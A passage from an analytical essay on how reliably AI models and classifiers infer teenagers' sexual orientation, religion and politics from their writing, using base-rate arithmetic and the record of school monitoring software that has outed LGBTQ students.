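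Later, in *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Robin Staab and colleagues asked several language models to infer personal details from people's Reddit posts. Larger models did consistently better, but as *Language Models Model Us* points out, the researchers compared the answers with what human investigators could discover, not with facts the posters had supplied. *Beyond PII* (2025) gives location, age, income and sex as examples of what language models can infer from text. Such details would be of little use to a parent, who already knows a child's age, sex and address.

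### Politics in ordinary conversation

Of the three traits, politics has the best recent evidence. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* used arguments by 3,511 users of Debate.org, a debating site, who had identified themselves as Republicans or Democrats. It also used up to 100 recent comments from each of 2,000 Reddit users, half from a conservative forum and half from a Democratic one, whose comments other members had received well. It excluded comments in those two forums because it had used them to label each person's politics.

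The researchers asked two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which party each writer was closer to. They averaged F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, over the two parties, so that guessing would score about 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. GPT-4o scored higher than Llama-3.1-8B.

| What GPT-4o used | Debate.org (F1) | Reddit (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| One text on any topic | 0.65 | 0.62 |
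| A person's non-political texts | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| A person's political texts | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On Reddit, a "text" meant everything a user had written in one forum. For the last two rows, the researchers took a majority vote among only the texts for which the model's confidence was highest. This helped because the F1 score was about 0.5 for the texts with the lowest confidence and above 0.8 for those with the highest.

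Some of the material labelled "non-political" is close to politics. The label covers everything outside the category called "Politics", including debates about abortion filed under health and debates about religion, which predicted a user's party almost as well (0.74) as political debates did. The researchers repeated the test without texts that a separate classifier had flagged as political and report that accuracy remained strong, so openly political passages can't be the whole explanation.

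Some other clues were cultural. GPT-4o was more confident about texts that mentioned Tesla or Taylor Swift than about texts with words such as "car" or "space". "Minimum wage" was also informative, although supporters of both parties used it about equally often, so the surrounding text must have mattered. Sport, music, fashion and films were less revealing than religion or science. A teenager's messages probably contain more about music than about the minimum wage, but plenty of teenagers argue about religion and climate change.

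Advertisements are a less obvious source. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Chen, Tag and colleagues analysed more than 435,000 Facebook ads that 891 Australian adults saw between 2021 and 2023. The volunteers had installed a browser plugin that recorded the ads. In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped letting advertisers target people by categories such as political belief, religious practice or sexual orientation, but its system still decides who sees which ad. In *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026), Baiyu Chen told UNSW Media that the ads "are not random", because such systems rely on what they have already inferred about each person.

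Chen and colleagues used the model Gemini 2.0 Flash to describe each ad, interpret each browsing session and combine the results into a profile. The model chose the correct party preference from five answers for 40% of users, or 42% when given some Australian context. Naming Labor for everyone would have worked nearly as well, since 37% of the volunteers supported it. The researchers call the model's results dramatically better than their baselines, but the baseline that was right only 3% of the time seems to have named the Liberal–National Coalition for everyone, and only 28 of the 891 volunteers supported the Coalition.

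When six people and several models tried to guess party preference from the ads in a single session, the people were right 25% of the time on average and the models between 25% and 32%. Random guessing among the five answers would be right 20% of the time. The ads revealed much more about gender than about politics, and Gemini 2.0 Flash got gender right for about three-quarters of users. The researchers didn't test religion or sexual orientation.

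An assistant with web access may label someone's politics after seeing very little. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, on the usernames of 1,384 people whose political views were known from a survey. The models had to choose between strongly liberal, strongly conservative and a broad middle group. They were less accurate about politics than about age, gender or social class. GPT-4o was right more than half the time and o3 less than half. GPT-4o did significantly worse with conservatives than with the other groups.

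The same researchers also created 48 dummy accounts on X, which suspended 21 of them, leaving only a name and profile picture visible. The models still answered, and their political guesses were about as accurate as for the 27 accounts with visible posts. The sample is too small to establish much, but the result suggests that the models may have relied on the name or picture even when posts were available. A father who asked about his daughter's account would probably assume that the answer came from her posts.

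### Sexual orientation in people's writing

*What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (Hinds and Joinson, 2018) found only seven studies that had tried to infer sexual orientation from online data. The studies used data such as friendships, Likes, check-ins and photos from a dating site. None used what people had written, which is most of what a parent with a child's messages would have.

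*Language Models Model Us*, a research post from 2024, describes a test of whether GPT-3.5 could tell if people were straight, bisexual or gay from about 300 words of the essays they wrote for their profiles on the dating site OkCupid in 2012. The model was right 67% of the time. A baseline that used only how common each orientation was among the writers was right 93% of the time.

If about 93% of the writers were straight, most of the model's mistakes must have been about straight people. It was wrong about 33 in every 100 writers. At most seven of those 33 could have been gay or bisexual, so at least 26 were straight people it had labelled gay or bisexual. The model was right about gender 86% of the time, so the essays did contain personal clues it could use.

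Some essays may have stated the writer's orientation, since the researchers removed profiles with words that revealed gender but not those with words that revealed orientation. The model's probabilities were more useful than its labels. After a statistical correction, they predicted orientation better than the baseline's probabilities, although the share of correct labels rose only to 70%.

GPT-3.5 is out of date, and current models would probably do better. A brief comparison with a 2024 version of GPT-4, which is also old now, showed no clear improvement, which surprised the researchers. The test shows that an assistant could infer some personal characteristics well and sexual orientation badly, so success with age or gender is a poor reason to trust it about whether someone is gay.

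### What is known about religion

The evidence on religion is much thinner. The AUC of 0.82 from Facebook Likes measures how well Christians could be told from Muslims, and 90% of the people in that comparison were Christians. The two groups probably differed in family background and in the music and television they grew up with, as well as in belief, and their Likes could reflect any of these differences.

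A devout parent usually wants to know whether a child raised in the faith still believes. A girl who has stopped believing in God keeps the same relatives, mostly the same friends and perhaps the same Likes, including her church's page. A model that can tell Christians from Muslims might therefore be unable to distinguish her from a sister who still believes. The study didn't compare believers with people who had left their religion, and the newer studies of Reddit comments, ads and social media accounts didn't test religious belief.

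A change in behaviour, such as no longer opening a prayer app, might be more informative than any single record, but it could have other causes.

### From adults' posts to a teenager's messages

As in the face studies, most of the people studied were adults, and many had already made the trait public. The average user in the Likes study was about 25. Kosinski and colleagues counted men as gay if their Facebook profiles said they were interested in men. A boy who has told nobody may be more careful about what he Likes. The Reddit users in the political study were popular members of partisan forums. The models had to choose between two parties, and a 14-year-old may support neither.

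Teenagers may also write in ways that reveal less. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) used over a million Reddit comments to test how well simple classifiers could predict gender, country, personality type and whether someone was under 25. Averaged across the forums studied, the classifiers' F1 scores were about 0.25 higher for gender and 0.24 higher for age than the scores from always guessing the most common answer. But Agarwalla and Sayer had first searched for promising combinations of trait and forum, so the classifiers would probably do worse on a random combination.

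Agarwalla and Sayer found introversion harder to predict in a forum for teenagers, where people wrote short replies full of slang and jokes, than in political forums, where comments were longer and more argumentative. They didn't test sexual orientation, religion or political views. If those traits follow the same pattern, a teenager's chat messages would be harder to interpret than the essays and debates in the other studies.

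However, a parent may have far more material than the researchers did, and years of messages might make up for the slang. None of these studies used private messages, where people are often franker than on a public profile.

Models also make assumptions about people based on details such as their name or age group. For *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Brignac and colleagues asked four models to invent profiles of people from only a name or a description such as an age group. GPT-4o mini invented 50 members of Generation Z, which includes many of today's teenagers. All 50 were liberal, none had a religion and 49 were LGBTQ. Llama 3.1 made 54% of its Generation Z profiles Buddhist. When given names typical of white Americans, all four models made most of the people Jewish.

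These people were fictional, and a model may produce more variety when inventing people than when judging real ones. The four models also date from 2024. Even so, GPT-3.5's mistakes with the dating essays went in the same direction. If a model assumes by default that a teenager is liberal, non-religious and a member of a sexual minority, its answers will tend to confirm what some conservative religious parents already fear.

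Newer models can also judge writers by stereotype. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written formally and cautiously. Claude Fable 5 matched that answer correctly in 33 of 36 trials, but three other models gave it to an adult in 81% to 90% of trials. Those three did no better than chance overall, yet reported average confidence of 73% to 88%.

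Lee used only three texts, and chose them because they ran against the stereotype, so the experiment doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. Unlike in the political study, higher confidence didn't go with more correct answers for five of the six models, so a model's stated confidence can be worthless. DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate and the most confident. After Lee revealed the writers' ages, most of its explanations mentioned stereotyping. A parent who asked an assistant to explain a mistake might get a similarly sensible explanation, but that would be no reason to trust the next answer.

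A parent can make these problems worse by choosing what to upload. The political study used each person's recent Reddit comments, whatever they were about, but a worried mother is more likely to copy the messages that worried her. Suppose her son has sent 8,000 messages this year, including hundreds about a girl in his class, and she uploads 30, mostly about one male friend. He will appear to write about little else, and the assistant can't take the messages about the girl into account unless his mother mentions them.

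A mother who asks "Is my son gay?" also tells the assistant that someone who has known him all his life thinks he might be. That is some evidence, but if the assistant relies on it, its answer partly repeats her suspicion back to her. Even accurate background information can mislead a model. In Lee's experiment, Claude Fable 5 became significantly less accurate when Lee truthfully added that the answers came from a community-college biology final.

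Uploading everything would largely solve the problem of selection, but it would also expose far more of the private lives of the son and his friends.

### When the child has put it in words

These doubts about accuracy mostly disappear if the messages contain a plain statement. If a boy has written "I'm gay" to a friend, the assistant only has to find and understand that sentence, which current models can do easily. GPT-3.5's poor results with dating essays are irrelevant here. If a company refused his mother's request because AI can't reliably tell who is gay, it would be giving her a false reason, and she could fairly object.

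The assistant could still mistake a joke or a friend's prank for a sincere statement, or report that a daughter doubts God when her doubts ended two years ago. The surrounding messages will often clear up such mistakes, so the assistant should be careful but need not refuse because of them.

A company might therefore consider a rule that the assistant reports stated traits and declines to infer unstated ones. This would prevent most of the errors described above, but it wouldn't protect a boy who had confided in a friend, since the assistant would tell his mother what he had said. A mother who knew the rule would also learn from a refusal that her son hadn't written anything of the kind.

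## Why a good classifier still misjudges individuals

A mother whose son is classified as gay wants to know how likely it is that he really is. That probability is the classifier's precision, which depends on both the quality of the classifier and how common being gay is among boys like him. She can't learn how common it is from the AUC or accuracy in a study's headline.

### Counting the wrong labels

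If a test correctly classifies 80% of the people who have a trait and 80% of those who don't, its recall is 80%. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of people without the trait whom it labels as having it, is 20%.

Suppose someone runs the test on 1,000 boys, of whom 70 are gay and 930 are straight. It labels 56 of the gay boys (80%) as gay, but also 186 of the straight boys (20%). Of the 242 boys labeled gay, only 56, or 23%, are gay. Straight boys outnumber gay boys so heavily that 20% of them is a larger group than 80% of the gay boys.

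The same calculation works for any trait. If *p* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = (*p* × *r*) / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The top line is the share of all the boys who get the label correctly, and the bottom line adds those who get it wrongly. Statisticians call this *Bayes' rule*. With the same test and different base rates, it gives these results per 1,000 people:

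| Base rate | People labelled | Of those, have the trait | Precision | People with the trait missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 212 | 16 | 7.5% | 4 |
| 7% | 242 | 56 | 23% | 14 |
| 25% | 350 | 200 | 57% | 50 |
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 100 |

In every row, the test classifies 800 of the 1,000 people correctly, so a company could truthfully advertise it as 80% accurate in all four cases. But a "yes" has an 80% chance of being correct only in the last row.

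The calculation is shorter with odds. This test's recall divided by its false-positive rate is 4, so a "yes" multiplies the odds by 4. Odds of 7 to 93 become 28 to 93, which is again a probability of 23%.

A better model would help, but to reach 90% precision at a base rate of 7% without losing any recall, it would have to mislabel only about six of the 930 straight boys, compared with 186 in the original test. More computing power won't achieve that if the evidence is ambiguous, as a liking for musicals is.

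A plain statement can be that strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of gay boys have told a friend "I'm gay" in a message, and one straight boy in 1,000 has too. A search would find 21 gay boys and about one straight one, with a precision of roughly 96%. If one straight boy in 100 had written it as a joke, and the assistant couldn't recognise jokes, precision would fall to about 69%. So the base rate still matters for a stated trait, but reading the surrounding messages would remove most of the false matches.

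### An AUC of 0.91 among 1,000 men

News reports often described Wang and Kosinski's face classifier as 91% accurate because its AUC for men was 0.91 when it was given five photos of each man. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist and co-founder of fast.ai, called that use of "accuracy" very unusual and "quite misleading".

An AUC is based on pairs of one gay man and one straight man, but gay men are a small minority of the population. In a group of 70 gay men and 930 straight men, an AUC of 0.91 means that, on average, about 84 straight men (9% of 930) would be rated more likely to be gay than a given gay man. That is more than the number of gay men in the group. With one photo of each man, where the AUC was 0.81, the figure would be about 177.

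Wang and Kosinski's own simulation used these proportions and five photos per man. How well the model did depended on how many of the top-ranked men it labelled gay:

| Men labelled gay | Actually gay | Actually straight | Gay men missed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 47 | 53 | 23 | 76 |
| Top 30 | 23 | 7 | 47 | 54 |
| Top 10 | 9 | 1 | 61 | 62 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

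Labelling the 100 top-ranked men as gay produces more mistakes than calling everybody straight. The ranking is still informative, since 47% of that group were gay compared with 7% of all the men, which Howard agrees is a lot better than random. A list that is nearly half right could be very useful to an advertiser, or to a government looking for people to harass. But if a mother asks about her son, a "yes" is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

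Only the highest scores justify much confidence. Nine of the top ten men were gay. A mother whose son scored that high would have good reason to believe the result if her classifier worked as well on teenagers' snapshots as this one did on men's dating photos. She would also need to see the score, but a general assistant usually gives a verdict in words. In Lee's experiment with handwritten exam answers, several models' stated confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right.

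### How common the traits are

The base rate for sexual orientation depends first on what the mother means by "gay". The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveys high-school students, and its *Overview and Methods for the Youth Risk Behavior Surveillance System* reports that in 2023, 4.0% identified as gay or lesbian and 11.4% as bisexual. Another 4.3% described their identity some other way, 4.4% were unsure or questioning, and 2.5% didn't know what the question was asking. The 80% test has a precision of 14% if only gay and lesbian students count, and 42% if bisexual students count too.

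Boys and girls also differ a lot. Ferguson (2026), in *Number of young teenagers identifying as LGB falls by over a third*, reports psychologist Jean Twenge's analysis of the CDC's 2025 data, in which 7% of high-school boys and 22% of girls identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual. The 7% row in the first table therefore fits American boys quite well if bisexual boys are counted. For girls, precision would be 53%, but a large share of the girls counted identified as bisexual. Among ninth-grade girls, who are mostly 14 or 15, 17% identified as lesbian or bisexual and 13% as bisexual, so the relevant rate for a parent who asks whether a daughter is a lesbian is about 4%.

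These figures can change faster than anyone rebuilds a classifier. *An Overlooked Explanation for Increasing Suicidality* (Cimpian and McQuillan, 2025), which uses earlier rounds of the same survey, reports that the share of girls identifying as LGBQ rose from 15% in 2015 to 34% in 2021. Christianity Daily's *Fewer U.S. Teens Identify as Gay, Lesbian or Bisexual, CDC Data Shows* reports a later fall, citing Twenge's figures that 30% of ninth-grade girls identified as lesbian or bisexual in 2021 and 17% in 2025. That fall would have reduced the precision of an unchanged 80% test from 63% to 45%.

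Surveys can miss people too, since a boy who hides his orientation at home may not trust a questionnaire at school. According to *Multiple and frequent tobacco product use by sexual minority youth*, 13.5% of middle- and high-school students declined to answer the question about sexual identity in the 2023 National Youth Tobacco Survey, far more than the 2.9% who said they were gay or lesbian. The students who declined used tobacco about as often as straight students did (7.4% and 7.8%) and less than half as often as gay and lesbian students (16.8%). This is weak evidence that most of them weren't concealing that they were gay or lesbian.

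An employer starts from adult figures, which are lower overall. *Increases in LGB Identification Among US Adults, 2014–2021* (Twenge, Wells and Le, 2024) found that the share of adults identifying as lesbian, gay or bisexual rose from 3.4% in 2014–15 to 5.5% in 2020–21. Gallup's figure for 2024 was 9.3%, but that included transgender people. The rate also depends on age. Another analysis by Twenge, reported in the magazine Relevant, put it at just over 15% among adults aged 18 to 24 in 2025, down from 20% in 2022. If 5.5% of employees were lesbian, gay or bisexual, four out of five of those the test labelled as such would be straight.

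#### Religion and politics

For religion, the useful base rate is the share of children in a given kind of family who have left the family's faith. The Pew Research Center surveyed American parents and their teenagers together in 2019. Its 2023 summary, *Most U.S. Parents Pass Along Their Religion and Politics to Their Children*, reports that 82% of Protestant parents had a Protestant teenager and 81% of Catholic parents had a Catholic one. So nearly one in five of these teenagers didn't share the parent's affiliation, and some of those had joined another religion. At a base rate of 18%, the 80% test would have a precision of 47%.

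No study covered so far has shown that a classifier can recognise lost faith this well, so 47% is probably generous. The Pew figures also measure affiliation, not belief. A girl who still calls herself Catholic because her family is Catholic counts as having stayed, even if she stopped believing in God a year ago. If her parents care mainly about belief, the relevant base rate is probably higher than 18%, but we can't tell how much higher from these figures.

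For politics, the base rate can be close to 50%, such as when an employer wants to know which of two parties with similar local support an employee prefers. A "yes" from the 80% test is then right about 80% of the time, and the remaining problem is the quality of the evidence.

Parents can start with a better estimate than 50%, because they know what kind of home the child grew up in. In the Pew survey, 81% of parents who were Republicans or leaned that way had a teenager who did too, and the same was true of 89% of parents on the Democratic side. A Republican father who fears that his son is a Democrat should therefore start at no more than about 19%, and a Democratic mother who fears that her child is a Republican at no more than about 11%.

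| Who is asking, and what | Base rate | Precision of the 80% test |
|---|---|---|
| A parent, whether a son is gay or bisexual | 7% | 23% |
| A parent, whether a daughter is lesbian or bisexual | 22% | 53% |
| A Protestant parent, whether a teenager has a different affiliation or none | 18% | 47% |
| A Republican parent, whether a teenager is a Democrat | 19% | 48% |
| A Democratic parent, whether a teenager is a Republican | 11% | 33% |
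| An employer, whether an employee is lesbian, gay or bisexual | 5.5% | 19% |
| An employer, which of two equally popular parties an employee prefers | 50% | 80% |

No base rate can rescue a two-party label for a teenager who supports neither party.

### A parent who already suspects something

A mother who asks whether her son is gay usually has a reason, and she has watched him for 15 years. If her reason is a good one, it would be wrong to give her the figure for an average boy. This is probably the best objection to everything above, and Bayes' rule supports it. If her reason raises the starting probability that he is gay from 7% to 25%, a "yes" from the 80% test brings it to 57%. If the starting probability is 50%, a "yes" brings it to 80%.

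A mother's suspicion that her son is gay is weaker evidence if mothers of straight sons often suspect the same thing. One common reason for suspicion is that a boy seems feminine or a girl seems masculine. *Childhood Sex-Typed Behavior and Sexual Orientation* (1995), a review by the psychologists J. Michael Bailey and Kenneth Zucker, combined studies that asked gay and straight adults about their childhood play, friends and interests. On average, gay men remembered being much more feminine as boys than straight men did, and lesbians remembered being more masculine as girls than straight women did. Bailey and Zucker estimated that about half of boys as feminine as the typical gay man remembered being would grow up to be gay, but only about 6% of girls as masculine as the typical lesbian remembered being would grow up to be lesbians.

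The gap is so wide mainly because many straight girls are tomboys, while very few straight boys are equally feminine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of each sex is gay, and that half of the gay boys are feminine and half of the gay girls are tomboys. Among 1,000 boys, ten would be gay and feminine. If 1% of straight boys are also feminine, that adds about ten more, and a mother who suspects that her feminine son is gay would be right half the time. Among 1,000 girls, ten would be lesbian tomboys. If 16% of straight girls are also tomboys, that adds about 157 more, and a mother who suspects that her tomboy daughter is gay would be right 6% of the time.

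A mother has real evidence about her young son's sexuality if he is strikingly feminine, but very little about her daughter's if she is a tomboy. Bailey and Zucker's figure for boys applies to quite unusual behaviour, though, and not to good grooming or a dislike of football. It also relies on memories, and a gay man may remember his childhood differently once he knows he is gay.

A later Dutch study didn't rely on memory. In *Gender Variance in Childhood and Sexual Orientation in Adulthood* (2013), Thomas Steensma and colleagues used a checklist that parents had filled in about 879 children from the general population in 1983, and asked the same people about their orientation 24 years later. Between 10% and 12% of those whose parents had noticed gender-variant behaviour reported a homosexual orientation, compared with 1% to 2% of the others. The behaviour was informative, but nearly nine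 in ten of the children who showed it didn't grow up to be gay. For a child with an 11% probability of being gay, a "yes" from the 80% test would raise it to 33%.

#### Counting the same clue twice

All these calculations assume that the test brings new evidence, but often it doesn't. Suppose a mother suspects her son is gay because he dresses well and prefers the theatre to football. If these clues are as good as the 80% test, which is generous, they raise the probability from 7% to 23%. She then uploads his messages, and the assistant also says that he is probably gay, but if it bases this on the same clues, the probability is still 23%.

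The assistant's agreement adds no evidence, because it has labelled the same boys she would have. Of 1,000 boys, 242 fit the stereotype and 56 of those are gay, so the chance that a boy who fits it is gay is still 23% after the assistant agrees with her. If she treats its agreement as a second opinion, she will multiply the odds by four again and wrongly arrive at 55%.

In practice, the assistant's clues will partly overlap with hers. If the messages contain things she didn't know, the true figure lies somewhere between 23% and 55%. She can't easily tell where, because the assistant's explanation will probably sound like confirmation whichever clues it relied on. The overlap is likely to be large when she tells the assistant what she suspects or chooses which messages to upload.

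A suspicion deserves more weight when its grounds are independent of the clues the assistant uses. If a mother asks about her son because his sister let something slip, clues from his clothes would be additional evidence. But she has probably learned more from the sister's remark than she can from the assistant.

### Answers that go out of date

Even a correct label describes a teenager only at one moment. In *Developmental Patterns of Sexual Identity, Romantic Attraction, and Sexual Behavior Among Adolescents Over Three Years* (2019), J. L. Stewart and colleagues followed 744 high-school students in the southeastern United States and found that 19% changed how they labelled their sexual identity at least once during the study (26% of the girls and 11% of the boys). A teenager's label can change without their attractions changing. A boy may call himself straight at 14 because he hasn't yet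 admitted to himself that he isn't, or bisexual at 15 because it feels easier to say than gay.

The CDC surveys different students each time, so its falling figures are not evidence of this kind of change in individuals. The decline among ninth-grade girls shows only that the girls surveyed in 2025 answered differently from those surveyed in 2021.

Religious affiliation changes at least as much. In *Modeling the Future of Religion in America* (2022), Pew estimated that 31% of people raised Christian become unaffiliated between the ages of 15 and 29, and that about 21% of people raised without a religion become Christian. Most of that change may come after a child has left home, so a father who correctly learns that his 15-year-old daughter still believes knows rather little about what she will believe at 25. If she doesn't believe at 15, that may change too.

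Political loyalties also settle late. The political scientists M. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi interviewed American high-school seniors and their parents in 1965 and again in 1973. The young people's party loyalties had shifted considerably more than their parents'.

An assistant that reads several years of messages may also find good evidence for two different answers. A girl who argued for socialism at 13 and against it at 15 has left a long record of both. If the assistant adds up all the clues, it may report the view she argued for most often, which may not be the one she holds.

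### The wrong "no"

Most of the debate about errors concerns straight boys labelled gay and what may then happen to them. The test also misclassifies 14 of the 70 gay boys as not gay, and their parents receive that result.

At a base rate of 7%, a "no" is right 98% of the time, but the mother would be right 93% of the time if she assumed, without the test, that her son was straight. If she had good reason to put the chance that he isn't straight at 25%, a "no" would lower it to about 8%, roughly the figure for any untested boy, yet she may feel that the question is settled.

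She may stop leaving him openings to tell her. She might ask about girlfriends again, or laugh at the kind of joke she had been avoiding. If he does come out a year later, she may cite the computer's answer and tell him it's a phase. A father who reads that his daughter still believes may press ahead with her confirmation and mistake her reluctance for laziness. For an employee, a wrong "no" is mostly harmless and sometimes protective, since a hostile manager who believes it will leave him alone. Supportive parents, whom defenders of a right to know have in mind, lose the most from a wrong "no".

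Changing a classifier's cutoff score can't by itself reduce both false positives and false negatives. In Wang and Kosinski's simulation, labelling only the ten highest-scoring of 1,000 men as gay produced one false positive but missed 61 of the 70 gay men. An assistant that answered only for those ten would give no answer about the other 990, of whom 6% would be gay, compared with 7% of the whole group. A mother who got no answer about her son would have learned almost nothing, but she could easily take it for a "no".

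## What happens to people who are exposed

The harm an answer does depends largely on what the requester does with it. Nobody seems to have followed families in which a parent asked an AI assistant about a child's sexuality, religion or politics. The closest evidence comes from American schools, which for years have used software to scan students' writing and have sometimes told parents the results.

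### How school software flags a student

Gaggle, a Dallas company, scans the emails, chat messages and files in the Google and Microsoft accounts that schools give their students. Its software flags images, videos and keywords that could indicate self-harm, violence or sexual behaviour. Human moderators review the flagged material and notify the school if they find it troubling, and the school decides whether to call the parents. According to The 74 (2021), an American education news site, Gaggle collected more than 10 billion items in the 2020–21 school year and notified schools about 360,000 incidents, roughly one for every 28,000 items.

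GoGuardian focuses on students' browser activity. Teachers can watch students' screens live, administrators can look through browsing histories, and its Beacon tool uses machine learning to look for signs of suicide risk. Prince, who co-wrote an analysis of the product for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says alerts can go to school officials, parents and potentially the police. Bark scans similar material for schools and also sells an app to parents. At home, alerts go straight to the parent, with no moderator or counsellor reading them first.

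These companies market their products as safety tools, but Gaggle's keywords used to include "gay" and "lesbian". The company defended this by saying that LGBTQ teenagers are more likely than others to consider suicide, as Keierleber (2022) reported in *Trevor Project to Refund Donation From Student Surveillance Company*. A keyword match is cruder than the inferences in the previous sections, because a boy may type "gay" in a confession, an insult or an essay on Oscar Wilde. Whoever reads the flagged text has to work out which it is.

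### Two students in Minneapolis

The best-known outing happened in Minneapolis, where the schools used Gaggle from 2020 to 2022. Administrators contacted a student's parents after the software found LGBTQ keywords in the student's writing on a school laptop, according to Privacy International's *School monitoring software places LGBTQ at risk*. Bell (2021), in *Minneapolis Schools’ ‘Gaggle’ Software On Kids’ Devices Reports ‘Gay’, ‘LGBTQ’ Users*, credits the story to a Minneapolis school newspaper. Neither account describes how the parents reacted, so the case is evidence only that such outings happen.

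Teeth Logsdon-Wallace, a transgender student, was 14 when Keierleber interviewed him. He had written a class assignment about an earlier suicide attempt and how music therapy helped him cope. Gaggle alerted the district's security staff, and his parents learned of the assignment, which also mentioned his gender identity. They were supportive, but he said he had friends who were out at school and not at home, and that a call to their parents could be dangerous.

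Gender identity isn't one of the three traits covered here, but a gay student's assignment could have reached his parents the same way. The alert was about self-harm, and the student's gender identity was disclosed because it was in the same document. Schools could describe the risk and leave out the rest, as an assistant would under the middle position, but forwarding the file is easier.

The 74 obtained about 1,300 incident reports from the first six months of Gaggle's use in Minneapolis. Bell notes that about three dozen of them, or roughly 3%, involved LGBTQ terms. Around 30% of the incidents were about suicide and self-harm, and 38% were pornographic or sexual.

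### How often monitoring outs students

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington non-profit, regularly surveys American students about monitoring. In 2022, 29% of LGBTQ+ students said monitoring technology had outed them or someone they knew (*Hidden Harms*, 2022). By the summer of 2024 the figure was 18%, compared with 10% of other students (*Out of Step*, 2025). A later CDT report, *Hand in hand*, describes outing as a continuing problem that had not become more common by the 2024–25 school year.

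The 18% includes students who only know of someone who was outed, so it is not the share of LGBTQ+ students whom monitoring has outed. If a school outs one student and 200 others hear about it, all 201 can truthfully answer yes. The definition also covers gender identity and counts disclosure to anyone, so some of these students may have been exposed to a teacher but not to their parents. The sample size of 296 students alone gives a margin of error of about four percentage points. Still, even a small number of outings would be hard to reconcile with a product sold to protect children.

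In the earlier survey, 70% of LGBTQ+ students said schools should not share information revealing someone's orientation or gender identity with anyone. 47% thought it appropriate to tell parents about a possible mental health crisis, compared with 63% of other students. This suggests that many LGBTQ+ students distinguish between information about their safety and information about their identity.

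In 2023 Gaggle stopped flagging words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Downes notes in *Gaggle Drops LGBTQ Keywords from Student Surveillance Tool Following Bias Concerns* that the company cited greater acceptance of queer children in schools. This fits poorly with its earlier reason for flagging the words, which was that LGBTQ teenagers have a higher risk of suicide, because greater acceptance doesn't mean that the risk has gone. GoGuardian told the EFF that it had also removed LGBTQ terms. The EFF welcomed both changes but found that the tools still commonly flagged LGBTQ resources for words like "sex" or "breasts".

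Removing keywords like "gay" prevents one kind of outing but does little about the kind Logsdon-Wallace described, in which a word like "suicide" triggers the alert. A language model wouldn't need keywords to recognise a boy's account of a crush on another boy.

### Recent investigations and lawsuits

A March 2025 investigation into how schools in Vancouver, Washington, used the monitoring tool Gaggle found that anyone with a link could read files in which students had written about depression, heartbreak, addiction and bullying. The files had no password and included the students' names. According to Fortune (2025), which carried the investigation, such tools have outed some LGBTQ+ children and damaged trust between students and staff, but have also often helped counsellors reach students who might have struggled in silence. A parent who pastes a child's messages into an assistant creates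 a smaller collection of similar material, which other people may eventually read.

In August 2025, nine current and former students sued the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over its use of Gaggle, alleging that it had violated their privacy and the freedom of the student press. The district had agreed to exempt student journalists from Gaggle's scanning, but the students say it never did. During the case, the district quietly switched to a similar service called ManagedMethods. In the summer of 2026, a federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees because it had broken the state's open records law (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). That order dealt only with the records dispute, and a jury won't hear the main claims until January 2027.

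### What the alerts catch

Gaggle defends its alerts by saying they save lives, and some of its examples are hard to dismiss. Jason Matlock, then head of security for the Minneapolis schools, told The 74 that he received an alert about a suicide note in the middle of the night. He phoned the parents, who knew their child was struggling but not how badly, and the school got the student help. In a letter to US senators, Gaggle (2021) described a principal who received an alert about a girl on a Friday evening when the student database was down. He and the police chief raced to the school to find a phone number on paper, and the girl's mother reached her just as she was about to swallow pills.

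Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's founder, also told The 74 about a middle-school girl who had written in a digital journal that someone had raped her. Nobody in her life knew until the school found out through Gaggle and got her help. She hadn't chosen to tell the school, but she may well have been glad it found out. Defenders of a child's right to choose whom to tell have to accept that some children would be worse off if everyone always waited for them to speak.

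Gaggle's totals are much less convincing than its individual cases. The company said it saved more than 1,400 lives in the 2020–21 school year and, according to Youth Today's *How the rise of school surveillance software affects LGBTQ students*, 1,562 the following year. Around 3,000 of the roughly 42 million Americans aged 10 to 19 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 350 of the roughly 5 million students Gaggle monitored would die by suicide each year. Gaggle can't have prevented four times that many deaths unless those students were at far higher risk than their peers. It is probably counting students in serious danger, many of whom would have survived anyway. Helping them is still very valuable, but it isn't the same as saving their lives.

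Nobody outside the companies has shown how large the benefit is. In 2021, The 74 described independent research on such services as "all but nonexistent". EdSurge's *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (2025) reported that claims about lives saved still rested on the companies' internal data. Gaggle cites a white paper in which 85% of educators said that monitoring software helps reduce harassment of LGBTQ students, but Gaggle sponsored the paper, and educators' opinions don't measure harassment. Logsdon-Wallace thought the keywords were useless against bullying. He said he had been called almost every slur there is, and that bullies at his school didn't use the word "lesbian".

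Monitoring may also discourage the writing it depends on. In a CDT survey that The 74 cites, 58% of students said they didn't share their true thoughts or ideas because of monitoring. Jennifer Mathis of the Bazelon Center for Mental Health Law expected most students in distress to stop sharing anything once an alert had exposed them. If she is right, alerts make it harder for a school to find students who need help later.

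### Apps that report to a church leader

Some churches encourage members to install "accountability" apps, which are meant to help people avoid pornography. The apps record what users look at and send reports to a chosen partner, who may be a spouse, a parent or a church leader. In September 2022 Dhruv Mehrotra investigated two of them, Covenant Eyes and Accountable2You, for WIRED. Grant Hao-Wei Lin, a former member of a church called Gracepoint, had installed Covenant Eyes at a leader's request. The leader later emailed him about a report that included a search for "#Gay" and asked whether Lin had anything he needed to say.

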